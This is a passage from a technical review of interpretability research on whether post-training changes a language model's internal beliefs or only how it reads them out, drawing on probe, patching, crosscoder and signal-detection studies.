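| Advice that depends only on truth | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| "Do many people believe this?" | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Misconception, base features restored | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | Depends on where the model represents the speaker |
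| Misconception, same persona prompted in both models | – | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap disappears |

No two columns are the same, but no single row separates all five changes. The table also relies on assumptions that may not hold for a real model, such as that the writer and the expert would give the pianist the same advice. A real expert would probably give better advice, so a change of persona could change the letters as well as the quiz answers. A researcher who sees the advice change should therefore hold the persona constant before concluding that a belief has changed.

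### Sensitivity and criterion

The obscure truth exposed the wrapper because a wrapper lowers every claim by the same amount. Signal detection theory, from psychology, gives a general test for this. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* describes a person in a dark room who presses a button whenever a faint light appears. When the experimenter starts penalizing missed lights, the person presses more often, whether or not there is a light. Their criterion, the amount of evidence they require before pressing, has fallen, while their sensitivity, the ability to tell the two cases apart, has not changed.

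For true-or-false questions, let H be the share of true claims that the model calls true and F the share of false claims that it calls true. The standard formulas, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to language models, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ is the sensitivity, c is the criterion and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model with H = 80% and F = 40% has d′ = 1.1 and c = −0.3. If it becomes more reluctant to say "true", H might fall to 60% and F to 20%. Its sensitivity is still 1.1, but its criterion has risen to +0.3.

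A constant offset can move the criterion but can't reorder claims, because if L₁ is greater than L₂, then L₁ + b is greater than L₂ + b. It can still raise accuracy. In the toy model, the base log-odds are +3 for a common truth, −1 for an obscure truth, +1 for the misconception and −3 for a falsehood that nobody believes, so the base model gets two of the four right. The wrapper subtracts 2 from each, giving +1, −3, −1 and −5. The model now gets three right, although it still ranks the misconception above the obscure truth. The changed belief also gives three right answers, so accuracy alone would not distinguish it from the wrapper, but it lowers the misconception to the same log-odds as the obscure truth.

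Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a large offset in a real model. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small post-trained model, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from given premises. Half of the conclusions did not follow, but the model answered "YES" every time. Its log-odds distinguished valid from invalid conclusions much better than its answers did. A randomly chosen valid conclusion scored higher than a randomly chosen invalid one 89% of the time, but every score was on the "YES" side of zero. Subtracting the same number from every score raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

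This offset did not come from post-training, since the base version of the model had one too. An offset also can't explain every bad answer. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, a larger Qwen3 model ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones only 3% of the time in one version of the test. Subtracting a constant can't correct this, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

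Post-training can in principle produce something close to a pure criterion shift. Dong and colleagues asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a particular tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They steered some of the models towards acting, then trained each one to imitate its own steered copy. This moved the criterion in four models without a significant change in sensitivity. Training on the correct answers both raised sensitivity and moved the criterion.

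System prompts may work similarly. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. The prompts affected how readily models refused more than how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones.

Some changes that seem to shift only the criterion also change how well the probability of an answer separates right answers from wrong ones. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, had this effect in three models, partly because a different temperature produces different answers.

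Laubrock tested a piece of information that ought to act as a constant offset. The models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and the prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. A judge who takes this at face value should raise the log-odds of "AI" between the two prompts by the same amount for every text:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77

The six base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 on average, and by nearly the same amount for every text. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and by quite different amounts for different texts. Part of the increase comes from post-trained models giving more extreme log-odds in general. But the uneven shifts mean that the stated percentage no longer simply added a roughly fixed amount to the log-odds.

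### What a shifted criterion leaves open

A change in the criterion doesn't prove that post-training added a wrapper. Suppose training makes every claim less credible to the model by lowering x_t by 2. Every log-odds value then falls by 2, as it does when b = −2. The advice to the pianist distinguishes the two cases, because it moves from +1 to −1 under general disbelief but stays at +1 under the wrapper. Restoring the base model's features would also distinguish them, because it would undo the disbelief but leave the wrapper in place.

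Researchers who study perception in animals have the same problem. According to *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts*, a shift in an animal's response curve may come from what it perceives or from how it decides, and a simple two-choice task can't separate them. For language models, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a constant shift as a change of belief. It describes steering as adding a fixed amount to the log-odds of a concept, as if the model had started with a different prior (its degree of belief before seeing any evidence). The arithmetic is the same as for a wrapper, so the disagreement is about what the constant represents.

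A constant may also reflect only a preference for a word. In Dong and colleagues' study, most models said "Yes" less often than they should have. To find out why, the researchers reversed the question for 16 models, asking for example "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" now meant using the tool. If e is the model's threshold for evidence and n is its preference for "No", the constant is e + n with the original wording and e − n with the reversed wording, so half the sum is e and half the difference is n. In four models, the preference for "No" explained nearly all of the reluctance, while the other twelve were still reluctant without it.

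The same check works on the knuckle question if we ask the toy model whether it is true or false that knuckle-cracking does *not* cause arthritis. The base model gives "true" log-odds of −1. If post-training made the model require more evidence for the arthritis claim, the log-odds should rise to +1. If it only made the model less likely to say "true", the log-odds should fall to −3, and the model would affirm the arthritis claim more strongly than before.

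### A wrapper with unlimited conditions

So far the wrapper has added the same number to every claim. If the offset may depend on the claim s, a wrapper can imitate anything. Set

b(s) = L_new(s) − L_base(s)

and the wrapped base model gives exactly the new model's answers, whatever training did inside it. An offset of −2 for misconceptions and +2 for obscure truths copies the effect of reweighting on those claims. An offset of −2 for the arthritis claim, another −2 for the advice to the pianist and 0 for everything else copies the changed belief. No list of answers can rule out a wrapper of this kind.

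The usual theory of preference training has the same form. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the reference model has an exact ideal solution, which *EXACT* (2026) derives:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r and β are the score and the price of drifting, as before, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the base model serves as the reference, dividing the probability of "true" by that of "false" removes Z and leaves

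L_new = L_base + [r(x, "true") − r(x, "false")] / β

If "true" scores 0.2 less than "false" and β = 0.1, the offset for the arthritis claim is −2. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the same solution for direct preference optimisation.

The formula gives the probabilities an ideal model would reach on each prompt, but it doesn't describe how a network reaches them with one set of weights for all prompts. Any of the five changes could produce the same 27%, so the formula doesn't show that preference training only adds wrappers.

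A wrapper also needs a way to select which offset to apply. It can subtract 2 from misconceptions and add 2 to obscure truths by using b(s) = −2x_p, but that requires reading the popularity feature. The full equation then becomes L = x_t + 2x_p − 2x_p = x_t, which is the same as the new readout. A wrapper that reads no features needs a separate entry for the arthritis claim, each rephrasing of it and every piece of advice that depends on it, while a single change to x_t would handle them all.

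The wrapper account can therefore be tested only if it limits how complicated a wrapper may be, for example by the length of the program needed to produce the new behaviour. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Researchers often test whether a network carries out an algorithm by matching its internal states to the algorithm's steps. Under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the matching may be. Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect matches even for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. The same caution applies to a truth probe complicated enough to compute the answer itself.

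### Where the readout begins

The toy model writes all its features before reading any of them, whereas every layer of a real model both reads and writes. Suppose layer 5 writes the popularity feature at the statement, layer 15 copies it to the question with strength k, and the last layers read it there. With this extra step, the popularity term becomes g_p k r_p x_p. Now suppose post-training lowers k from 1 to 0.

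If a researcher restores the base model's states after layer 10, the copying still fails and the new answer stays, so the change looks like a new readout. If the researcher restores them after layer 20 instead, the copied feature and the old answer both return, so the same change looks like reweighting. In one of Laubrock's models, inserting the fine-tuned model's states for a statement into the base model transferred 82% of an improvement when done at layer 12 and none when done at layer 20 or later.

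The same problem applies to a changed belief. The value x_t is the result of earlier steps, which might combine a memory of medical studies with a memory of grandparents' warnings. If training makes the model give the studies more weight, someone who looks after that step will find that x_t has changed, while someone who looks before it will find the same two memories as in the base model and a new way of weighing them.

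Vision science has an old version of this dispute. *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback* describes one theory in which practice changes early visual processing and another, called "reweighting", in which practice changes only how later areas read it. The paper's recordings showed that neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area, fired more after learning. This suggests that the two processes are intertwined, because higher areas send signals back to lower ones. In a language model, later layers can't influence earlier ones within a single pass, so a boundary at a given layer is at least well defined.

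But a well-defined boundary may still be the wrong one. *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity* points out that the vision scientist David Marr treated the earliest feature maps as inputs to representations, not as representations. By that standard, a change in a language model's first layers might not count as a change in what the model represents.

The boundary between belief and answer could sensibly go at the last point where the quiz answer and the advice to the pianist depend on the same internal state. A change before that point can affect both, while a later change affects only one. This placement fits the reason for asking about beliefs, which was to predict what the model will do in other tasks. However, it depends on which tasks we choose, and a model may have no such shared state.

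### Is the dichotomy false?

The example supports the claim that "wrapper or rewiring" is a false choice if the terms are defined narrowly, with a wrapper as a constant offset and rewiring as a change in x_t. Reweighting, a new readout and a new persona are neither. Reweighting changes the computation that produces the answer without changing the evidence about arthritis. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) describes something similar in real models, where post-training seems to change when and how strongly a model uses attention heads it already had.

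The dichotomy covers every change except mixtures if we choose a layer and call any change before it rewiring and any change after it a wrapper. But the classification then depends on which layer we choose, and it puts reweighting in the same class as a changed belief, even though only the changed belief alters the advice to the pianist. This broad version of the dichotomy is true mostly by definition, and it doesn't predict what users and developers want to know.

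Training can also make several of these changes at once. If b falls to −1 and x_t to −2, the arthritis claim again ends up at −2 + 2 − 1 = −1, and the wrapper and the changed belief each account for half of the movement. Other combinations don't divide as cleanly. If g_p falls from 1 to 0.5 and r_p from 2 to 1, the popularity term drops from 2 to 0.5, a loss of 1.5. Restoring either one alone recovers 0.5, but restoring both recovers the full 1.5, so there is no single correct figure for how much of the change was reweighting and how much was readout.

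## Comparing models before and after post-training

We could tell the five changes apart in the toy model because we knew all its parts. Nobody knows all the parts of a real language model, so researchers started with small networks whose tasks they had designed, then compared the internal states of larger models before and after post-training.

### Where the word "wrapper" comes from

The term comes from *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, by Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023). They trained small networks on strings of letters, each with an instruction, such as to count how often a certain letter occurs. In the main experiment, they first trained a network to count letters, mostly "a", then fine-tuned it to count "b".

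The researchers built a shortcut into some of the fine-tuning data, where every string had exactly one more "b" than "a". The network could then get the right answer by learning to count "b", or by counting "a" as before and adding one. The second solution is literally a wrapper, because the fine-tuned network computes g(f(x)), where f(x) is the result of the old ability and g is a small correction, here "add one".

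Networks that had hardly ever counted "b" during pretraining took the shortcut and did well only on strings where it worked. To find the wrapper, Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve counting "a". After gentle fine-tuning, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and made counting "b" worse. In most settings, a linear probe could still read the number of "a"s from the internal states. It did noticeably worse only when fine-tuning used larger training steps on a network with little practice at counting "b".

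They also trained the fine-tuned networks to count "a" again. Networks with plenty of earlier training on "b" recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with little needed about 3,000. A comparison network that had only learnt to count "b" needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only with the larger step size.

A second experiment used small language models that wrote children's stories. Jain and colleagues trained them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had never seen a story with a twist. In one version, both models initially used twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 training steps, the model that had once written twists used them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%.

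A fast return shows that much of the old ability survived, but it doesn't show that a wrapper was hiding it. In the toy model, training can bring back the old answer about arthritis by changing a single number. Raising b from −2 to 0 removes a wrapper, raising g_p from 0 to 1 undoes reweighting, and raising r_p from 0 to 2 undoes a change of readout. Jain and colleagues interpreted their fastest recoveries as cases where fine-tuning had amplified an ability the network already had, which is closer to reweighting than to a wrapper.

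Even a changed belief could reverse quickly if it concerns a single fact, because one sentence is easy to teach. A few training steps on "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" might produce that answer even in a model that had never been trained on the claim. A researcher would need such a model as a control, like the one that had never been trained on a twist.

These experiments showed that fine-tuning can produce wrappers. But the clearest case came from a network with a few simple skills, fine-tuned on data that rewarded adding a wrapper. Ordinary post-training covers thousands of subjects, and adding a wrapper is rarely such an easy way to fit the data.

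### What stays in place in larger models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base models of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B with two post-trained versions of each: one with supervised fine-tuning only, and the developer's finished assistant, called Instruct.

To find where a model keeps the information that decides a true-or-false answer, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching within one model. They first ran a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded the internal states. They then ran a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the state at one layer and position with the state from the true statement. The measure was

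M = log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")]

after the replacement. A high value means that the replaced state carried information that helps make the model answer "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where the information is. Three positions stood out: the city, the country and the last token.

The maps hardly differed before and after post-training. For Llama, the correlations between the base model's map and those of its two post-trained versions ranged from 0.979 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. The figures for the Mistral Instruct model were similar, and the lowest correlation for the Mistral version with supervised fine-tuning was 0.968. In one further case the correlation was −0.08, but the fine-tuned model called false statements true with an average probability of 78%, so the method had little to detect.

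The high correlations partly reflect how the researchers prepared the maps. They rounded values to steps of a tenth and set everything in the lower half of the range to zero, so two maps agree perfectly wherever neither shows a strong effect. Individual values still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps are therefore good evidence that the locations stayed the same, but weaker evidence that the effect at each location stayed equally strong. They also don't show whether the content stayed the same, since the same positions could encode a different judgment about arthritis after training.

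Du and colleagues then looked for the truth direction. They averaged the internal states for true statements, averaged those for false ones, and took the difference:

t = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements)

The directions from the base and post-trained models were very similar. To test them, the researchers built each probe from five subjects and applied it to a sixth. They compared the base model's frozen probe with a probe refitted on each post-trained model. The results for Llama Instruct were:

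| Test subject | Base probe on base model | Refitted probe on Instruct | Frozen base probe on Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

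The frozen and refitted probes differed by less than four points on every subject for Llama and by at most 4.7 points for Mistral. The frozen probe did better in 12 of the 18 comparisons across both families. The researchers excluded the supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral from these tests because its probe results were no better than guessing.

The base model's direction also worked for steering the post-trained model. Du and colleagues added it to the post-trained model's states to turn "FALSE" into "TRUE", and subtracted it to do the reverse. On a scale where 1 means a complete reversal, the base direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 on Llama Instruct, and Llama Instruct's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88.

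Refusals gave a different result. The researchers computed a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests, and the base model's direction had little in common with those of the post-trained models. Llama Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its internal states lowered this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only lowered it to 95%. The base direction could still affect refusals, since adding it to the version with supervised fine-tuning made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests. Still, the refusal result shows that this method can detect a changed direction, which makes the finding that the truth direction stayed stable more convincing.

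Du and colleagues also checked one place where post-training might change a model's output without changing its beliefs. The last layer contains "entropy neurons", which make the model more or less confident without changing which token it ranks first. Post-trained models differ from base models in confidence, and these neurons could have been the cause. But the base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so they did not explain the difference.

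### Why patching works better in one direction

Du and colleagues next copied states between models. When they inserted the base model's states for a true statement into the post-trained model as it read a false one, the answer nearly always moved towards "TRUE". Copying in the other direction often failed. They concluded that post-training keeps the base model's representations of knowledge usable and develops new ones alongside them.

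This asymmetry is unsurprising given the order of training. The post-trained model began as the base model, so its later layers could already use the base model's states, and small changes to the weights do not necessarily destroy that ability. The base model, however, was never trained on states that post-training produced.

For example, suppose the base model represents the evidence for a true statement as 2 units in an old format. The post-trained model writes 1 unit in the old format and 1 in a new one, and its later layers read both. If the post-trained model receives the base model's state, it reads 2 + 0 = 2 units, as much as usual. If the base model receives the post-trained model's state, it reads only the 1 unit in the old format. It would read none if post-training had moved all the evidence to the new format.

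The failures may also be due to a difference in scale. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that, in a different pair of models, the chat model represented shared features with larger numbers than the base model did. If the Llama and Mistral models differ in the same way, a patch might push the base model outside the range it can handle, even if the patch contained no new kind of information.

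The asymmetry doesn't always hold either, because a base model can use some of what post-training produces. In Laubrock's experiment on AI-written text, states from a fine-tuned model improved the base model when inserted early enough. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a refusal direction from a post-trained model worked in the base model.

The failed patches are still evidence against the simplest wrapper account, in which post-training changes only the last layers. If that account were right, the two models would have the same states before those layers, and copying them would work in both directions. But the new representations might encode what kind of answer a true-or-false question calls for, rather than what is true. Stitching, which exchanges whole blocks of layers between the models, is another test of where the change lies.

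### What a preserved truth direction leaves open

The truth direction is an average over many statements, so the model's state for one statement can move a long way without changing the direction much. These results therefore don't show that post-training leaves a model's beliefs alone. Suppose a researcher computes t from 500 true and 500 false statements, and training moves the state for one false statement by an amount δ. The average for false statements moves by δ/500, and so does t. The probe score for the arthritis claim could go from +2 ("true") to −2 ("false") while the direction stayed almost the same.

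The figures for cities in the table suggest that statements did move. The same base probe classified 81.1% of the statements correctly in the base model and 95.9% in Llama Instruct, so at least 14% of them must have crossed the probe's threshold. Post-training may have moved individual statements to the correct side, or it may have shifted all of them by a similar amount, which left more of them on the correct side. The second would resemble a shift in criterion. We can't tell from accuracy alone which happened.

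To find out whether post-training changes a model's beliefs or only its answers, a researcher would record the frozen probe's score for each statement before and after training, then look at the claims the base model got wrong. Du and colleagues chose statements that were "simple and unambiguous", which suits a search for a general truth direction. But few people believe that Seattle is in France, so a researcher would learn little from these statements about popular misconceptions, where post-training is most likely to change the answer.

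The results count against one strong form of rewiring, in which post-training replaces the model's general way of separating plain truths from plain falsehoods. However, they cover only two model families and their standard assistant training. Other training may affect the truth direction more. Training a model to adopt a different persona can rotate that direction, and some reinforcement learning can make probes less reliable.

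### Objections to truth probes

One objection is that a truth probe may detect how plausible a statement sounds. In the toy model, suppose a probe computes the score

s = αx_t + βx_p

where x_t is the evidence for a claim and x_p its popularity, as before. For a familiar truth both are +1, and for an absurd falsehood both are −1. The probe classifies these correctly whether it reads only truth (α = 1, β = 0), only popularity (α = 0, β = 1) or some mixture. The arthritis claim has x_t = −1 and x_p = +1, so its score is β − α. A probe with α = 1 and β = 2 would call it true, even after a perfect result on cities.

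This objection applies to the probe results above. "Paris is in France" is a much more likely sentence than "Seattle is in France", and most true statements in the six test sets are likewise more likely than the false ones. Testing the probe on a new subject shows that it hasn't merely learnt facts about cities, but a probe that tracked plausibility could also pass that test. The direction that survived post-training could therefore partly represent plausibility.

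Better test statements can answer the objection. "Paris is not in Italy" is true, but people rarely write it. Hardly anyone writes "Seventy-eight is larger than seventy-three", which is true, or "Seventy-three is larger than seventy-eight", which is false. Du and colleagues included negations and number comparisons in their causal tracing, but not in the six test sets for the transferred probes. Popular misconceptions and obscure truths would be the most useful addition, because the false statements would then be more common than the true ones.

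A probe might also track what the current speaker is likely to assert. Lampinen and colleagues found such a direction when they told a model it was "opposite day". Du and colleagues learnt their directions from bare statements, with no question to answer, according to their paper's appendix. Those directions are therefore unlikely to reflect only that the model is about to write "TRUE". They could still represent what a typical writer would assert, so a careful comparison would use the same several speakers for both checkpoints.

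Another objection is that a probe can find information the model never uses. The usual reply is to steer the model by pushing its internal state along the probe's direction, which Du and colleagues did successfully. Steering shows that later layers respond to the direction when pushed, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on that direction without intervention, because the push may be larger than anything that occurs naturally.

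Removing a direction tests more directly whether a model ordinarily uses it. When Du and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama Instruct, refusals almost disappeared, so the model had evidently been relying on it. In their truth experiments, they added or subtracted the truth direction but did not remove it. If removing it made true-or-false answers much less accurate, that would be better evidence that the model uses it.

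Unused information matters here because a change of readout requires the base model to already contain it. If the base model represented the arthritis claim as false but didn't use this in its answer, a probe would detect the representation, but steering or removing it would not affect the answer.

Frozen and refitted probes can also disagree, for several possible reasons. Suppose that before post-training every true statement scores +2 and every false one scores −2, with the threshold at 0.

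- Training lowers every score by 3, to −1 and −5. The frozen probe now calls everything false and gets half the statements right. A refitted probe only has to move the threshold to be perfect again.
- Training rotates the truth direction by 90 degrees. The frozen probe can no longer separate the statements at all, but a refitted probe finds the new direction.
- Training destroys the information about truth, but true statements in the new sample happen to be longer. The refitted probe succeeds by detecting length.

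Someone who saw only the two accuracies might draw the same conclusion in all three cases. A researcher can identify the first case by checking whether the frozen probe still ranks true statements above false ones, and could identify the third by testing the refitted probe on subjects where truth and length are unrelated.

Refitting the probe doesn't always help, either. On Spanish translations, the probe that Du and colleagues fitted to Llama Instruct's own states scored 95.2%, while the frozen probe scored 98.9%. A refitted probe, like the original, depends on the subjects in its training data, so a small drop in its accuracy is weak evidence that the model has lost information.

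Probes are still useful, but their results need support from other methods. Jain and colleagues combined probes with pruning, retraining and checking which letters the network attended to, because each method has known weaknesses. A probe could have found the number of "a"s even if the network had stopped using it. The pruning results made it much more likely that the network was still using its old ability to count "a"s.

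### Evidence for reweighting

The clearest evidence that preference training can weaken a feature without removing it comes from a study of toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 medium, a small base model, before and after direct preference optimisation. Training on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

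Their analysis uses the fact that the output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … , where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed vector in the weights that makes certain words more likely. The number mᵢ measures how strongly the current state x activates vᵢ. It depends on a second fixed vector kᵢ and a nonlinear function σ. Lee and colleagues found a group of vectors that made insults and obscenities more likely. After training, these vectors were practically unchanged, but their activations mᵢ had fallen.

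The cause was many tiny changes in earlier layers, which together shifted the internal state away from the region that activates the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues call this shift an "offset", so it partly resembles a wrapper, but it acts before the layers that produce toxic words and is spread over much of the network. Lee and colleagues contrast it with the localized wrappers of Jain and colleagues, and suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model may explain the difference, because it encourages many small changes over a few large ones. A small edit to the weights restored the old behaviour, which confirms that the toxic vectors still worked.

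Later work corrected part of this account. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, examined GPT-2 medium and three larger models. The researchers took each model as it was before DPO and set its toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of the full reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across nearly all feed-forward neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more, with a net reduction.

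When Yang and colleagues copied the post-training activations of all the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after training into the original models, toxicity fell further than under the actual training in two models and nearly as far in the other two. This still fits reweighting, since the models kept their toxicity direction and moved less far along it. But no small group of neurons controlled toxicity on its own. If post-training weakens a "popular claim" feature in the same way, a researcher who looks for a few altered neurons behind the new answer about arthritis may not find them.

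Toxicity is easier to study than truth, because toxic words are visible in the output and particular vectors promote them. The claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis contains no words that mark it as false, since a model can also write "causes arthritis" in a true sentence about infection.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a task closer to factual reasoning. A model reads which object is in each of seven boxes, in sentences such as "The apple is in box F", and then completes "Box F contains the". They found 72 attention heads in the base model Llama-7B that carry out this task. Some heads find the position of the right object in the text, some pass the position on, and others then use it to fetch the object. With all other heads disabled, these 72 reached 66% accuracy, the same as the whole model.

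Two versions of the model that had been trained on arithmetic reached 82%. In both, the same 72 heads did the same jobs as before and reached 72% or 73% on their own. The rest of the improvement involved additional heads that performed the same functions, and the full mechanism in each version had about 175 heads. Training on arithmetic therefore combined reweighting with some recruitment of new parts, but it did not change the method of solving the task.

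Prakash and colleagues then copied the outputs of selected heads from the arithmetic models into the base model. Replacing the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise the base model to the arithmetic models' accuracy. The base model could evidently use the improved signals, unlike in many of Du and colleagues' patches, which copied the whole internal state. The arithmetic models also had narrower training than a finished assistant.

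The study also included Vicuna, which was trained on conversations with users and is the most like an assistant of the four models. Its accuracy was 67%, almost the same as the base model's, and the original heads accounted for 97% of that accuracy. Conversational training seems to have left this ability much as it was, so the evidence for a strengthened mechanism comes from arithmetic training.

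### Comparing whole sets of features

The studies of toxicity and boxes began with a behaviour and looked for its cause. A crosscoder allows a broader search. It is a separate small network that learns a list of features from the internal states of two models at once. Each feature j has one activation fⱼ for a given text, but a different direction in each model:

h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant and h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + constant

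If a feature's direction has about the same length in both models, both use it. A longer direction in the chat model means the chat model represents the feature more strongly. If the direction has almost no length in the base model, the feature looks specific to the chat model. Researchers had found many such features and suspected that post-training had created them.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at a middle layer, and found that most of the features that had looked specific to the chat model were also present in the base model. The usual training method for crosscoders penalizes long directions, so it can shrink a weak feature in the base model to nothing. It can also describe one concept with different features in the two models. To check for both errors, they measured how well each supposedly new feature could explain the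 base model's states.

Most of the chat-specific features passed the check under a different training method, which keeps only the strongest features and has no such penalty. Some responded to questions about the model's own feelings, and others to requests that the model should refuse. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Such features relate more to the role of assistant than to facts about the world.

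One chat-specific feature is more relevant to the knuckle question because it becomes active when the user states something false. It might combine information about truth that the base model already had with a new signal that someone needs correcting. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a feature that post-training created from an old one that now responds to different texts. The finding is therefore consistent with either rewiring or a new use for information the base model already had.

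The researchers also tested whether the features affect what the model writes. They added the chat model's version of the features to the base model's internal states, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This reduced the difference between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own by 78% over the first nine tokens of a reply, and by 59% over whole replies. The remaining difference came from parts of the internal states that the crosscoder did not capture, so a crosscoder's list of features is incomplete.

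Their evidence for reweighting, from one layer of one small model, is that the chat version represented shared features more strongly overall. This doesn't show that post-training strengthened the representation of truth relative to that of popularity, which is the change that would correct a misconception.

Later crosscoder studies suggest that the effect depends on the training method. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Every method preserved most features. Direct preference optimisation changed the direction of many shared features, while ORPO, which combines imitation and preference training in one step, weakened many of them. Two other methods changed the features little.

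Sinha and colleagues also refitted probes to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. In SmolLM3, probe accuracy rose from 77% to 92% after KTO, which trains on replies individually labelled as good or bad, but stayed at 77% after direct preference optimisation. The rise means the information became easier to read with a linear probe, but the model may already have had it in a form that the probe missed.

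Weaker features can also be a sign of damage. ORPO lowered the Llama model's average score on a chat benchmark from 6.3 to 2.1, so the weakened features in that model are a poor example of successful post-training. The researchers ran no causal tests, and they studied features related to preference, not truth. Their "base" models had also already been trained as assistants.

A crosscoder that covers more than two checkpoints could follow features from a true base model onwards. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) describes one that covers a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after reinforcement learning. Features are hard to match between separate crosscoders because each learns its own list. With a single list for all three models, researchers could check whether a feature for false statements by users was already present in the base model and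 how strongly each kind of training amplified it.

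## Exchanging parts between checkpoints

Researchers can stitch and patch between checkpoints to study how a model turns its features into an answer, which even a complete list of those features would not show. Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (November 2026) combines these methods with probes and uses judgments that have a known correct answer.

### Probes against the models' own answers

Laubrock compared six open base models of 4 to 12 billion weights with their post-trained versions: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5. Laubrock gave both versions of each model the same plain prompt, so any difference between their answers came from training, not the chat format.

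The main question was whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The prompt contains everything needed to answer, so a forgotten fact can't cause a wrong answer. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study and never published them, so no model could have memorised them.

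Each text's score was the log-odds of "AI" against "human", averaged over both orders of the two options. From the scores Laubrock computed a form of sensitivity that needs no threshold:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. It is 76% when d′ is 1, 50% when d′ is 0 and 24% when d′ is −1. A negative d′ means the model tends to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, which a shifted criterion can't cause.

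### Authorship: worse answers after post-training

Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well, so the useful cues were mostly ordinary matters of vocabulary and style. The models' own answers hardly used them. The table gives the d′ of the answers before and after post-training:

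| Model | Chats | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | +0.48 → −0.34 | +0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → +0.07 | +1.64 → +0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | +0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → +0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | +0.07 → −0.07 | +0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | +0.60 → +0.04 | +0.01 → +0.39 |

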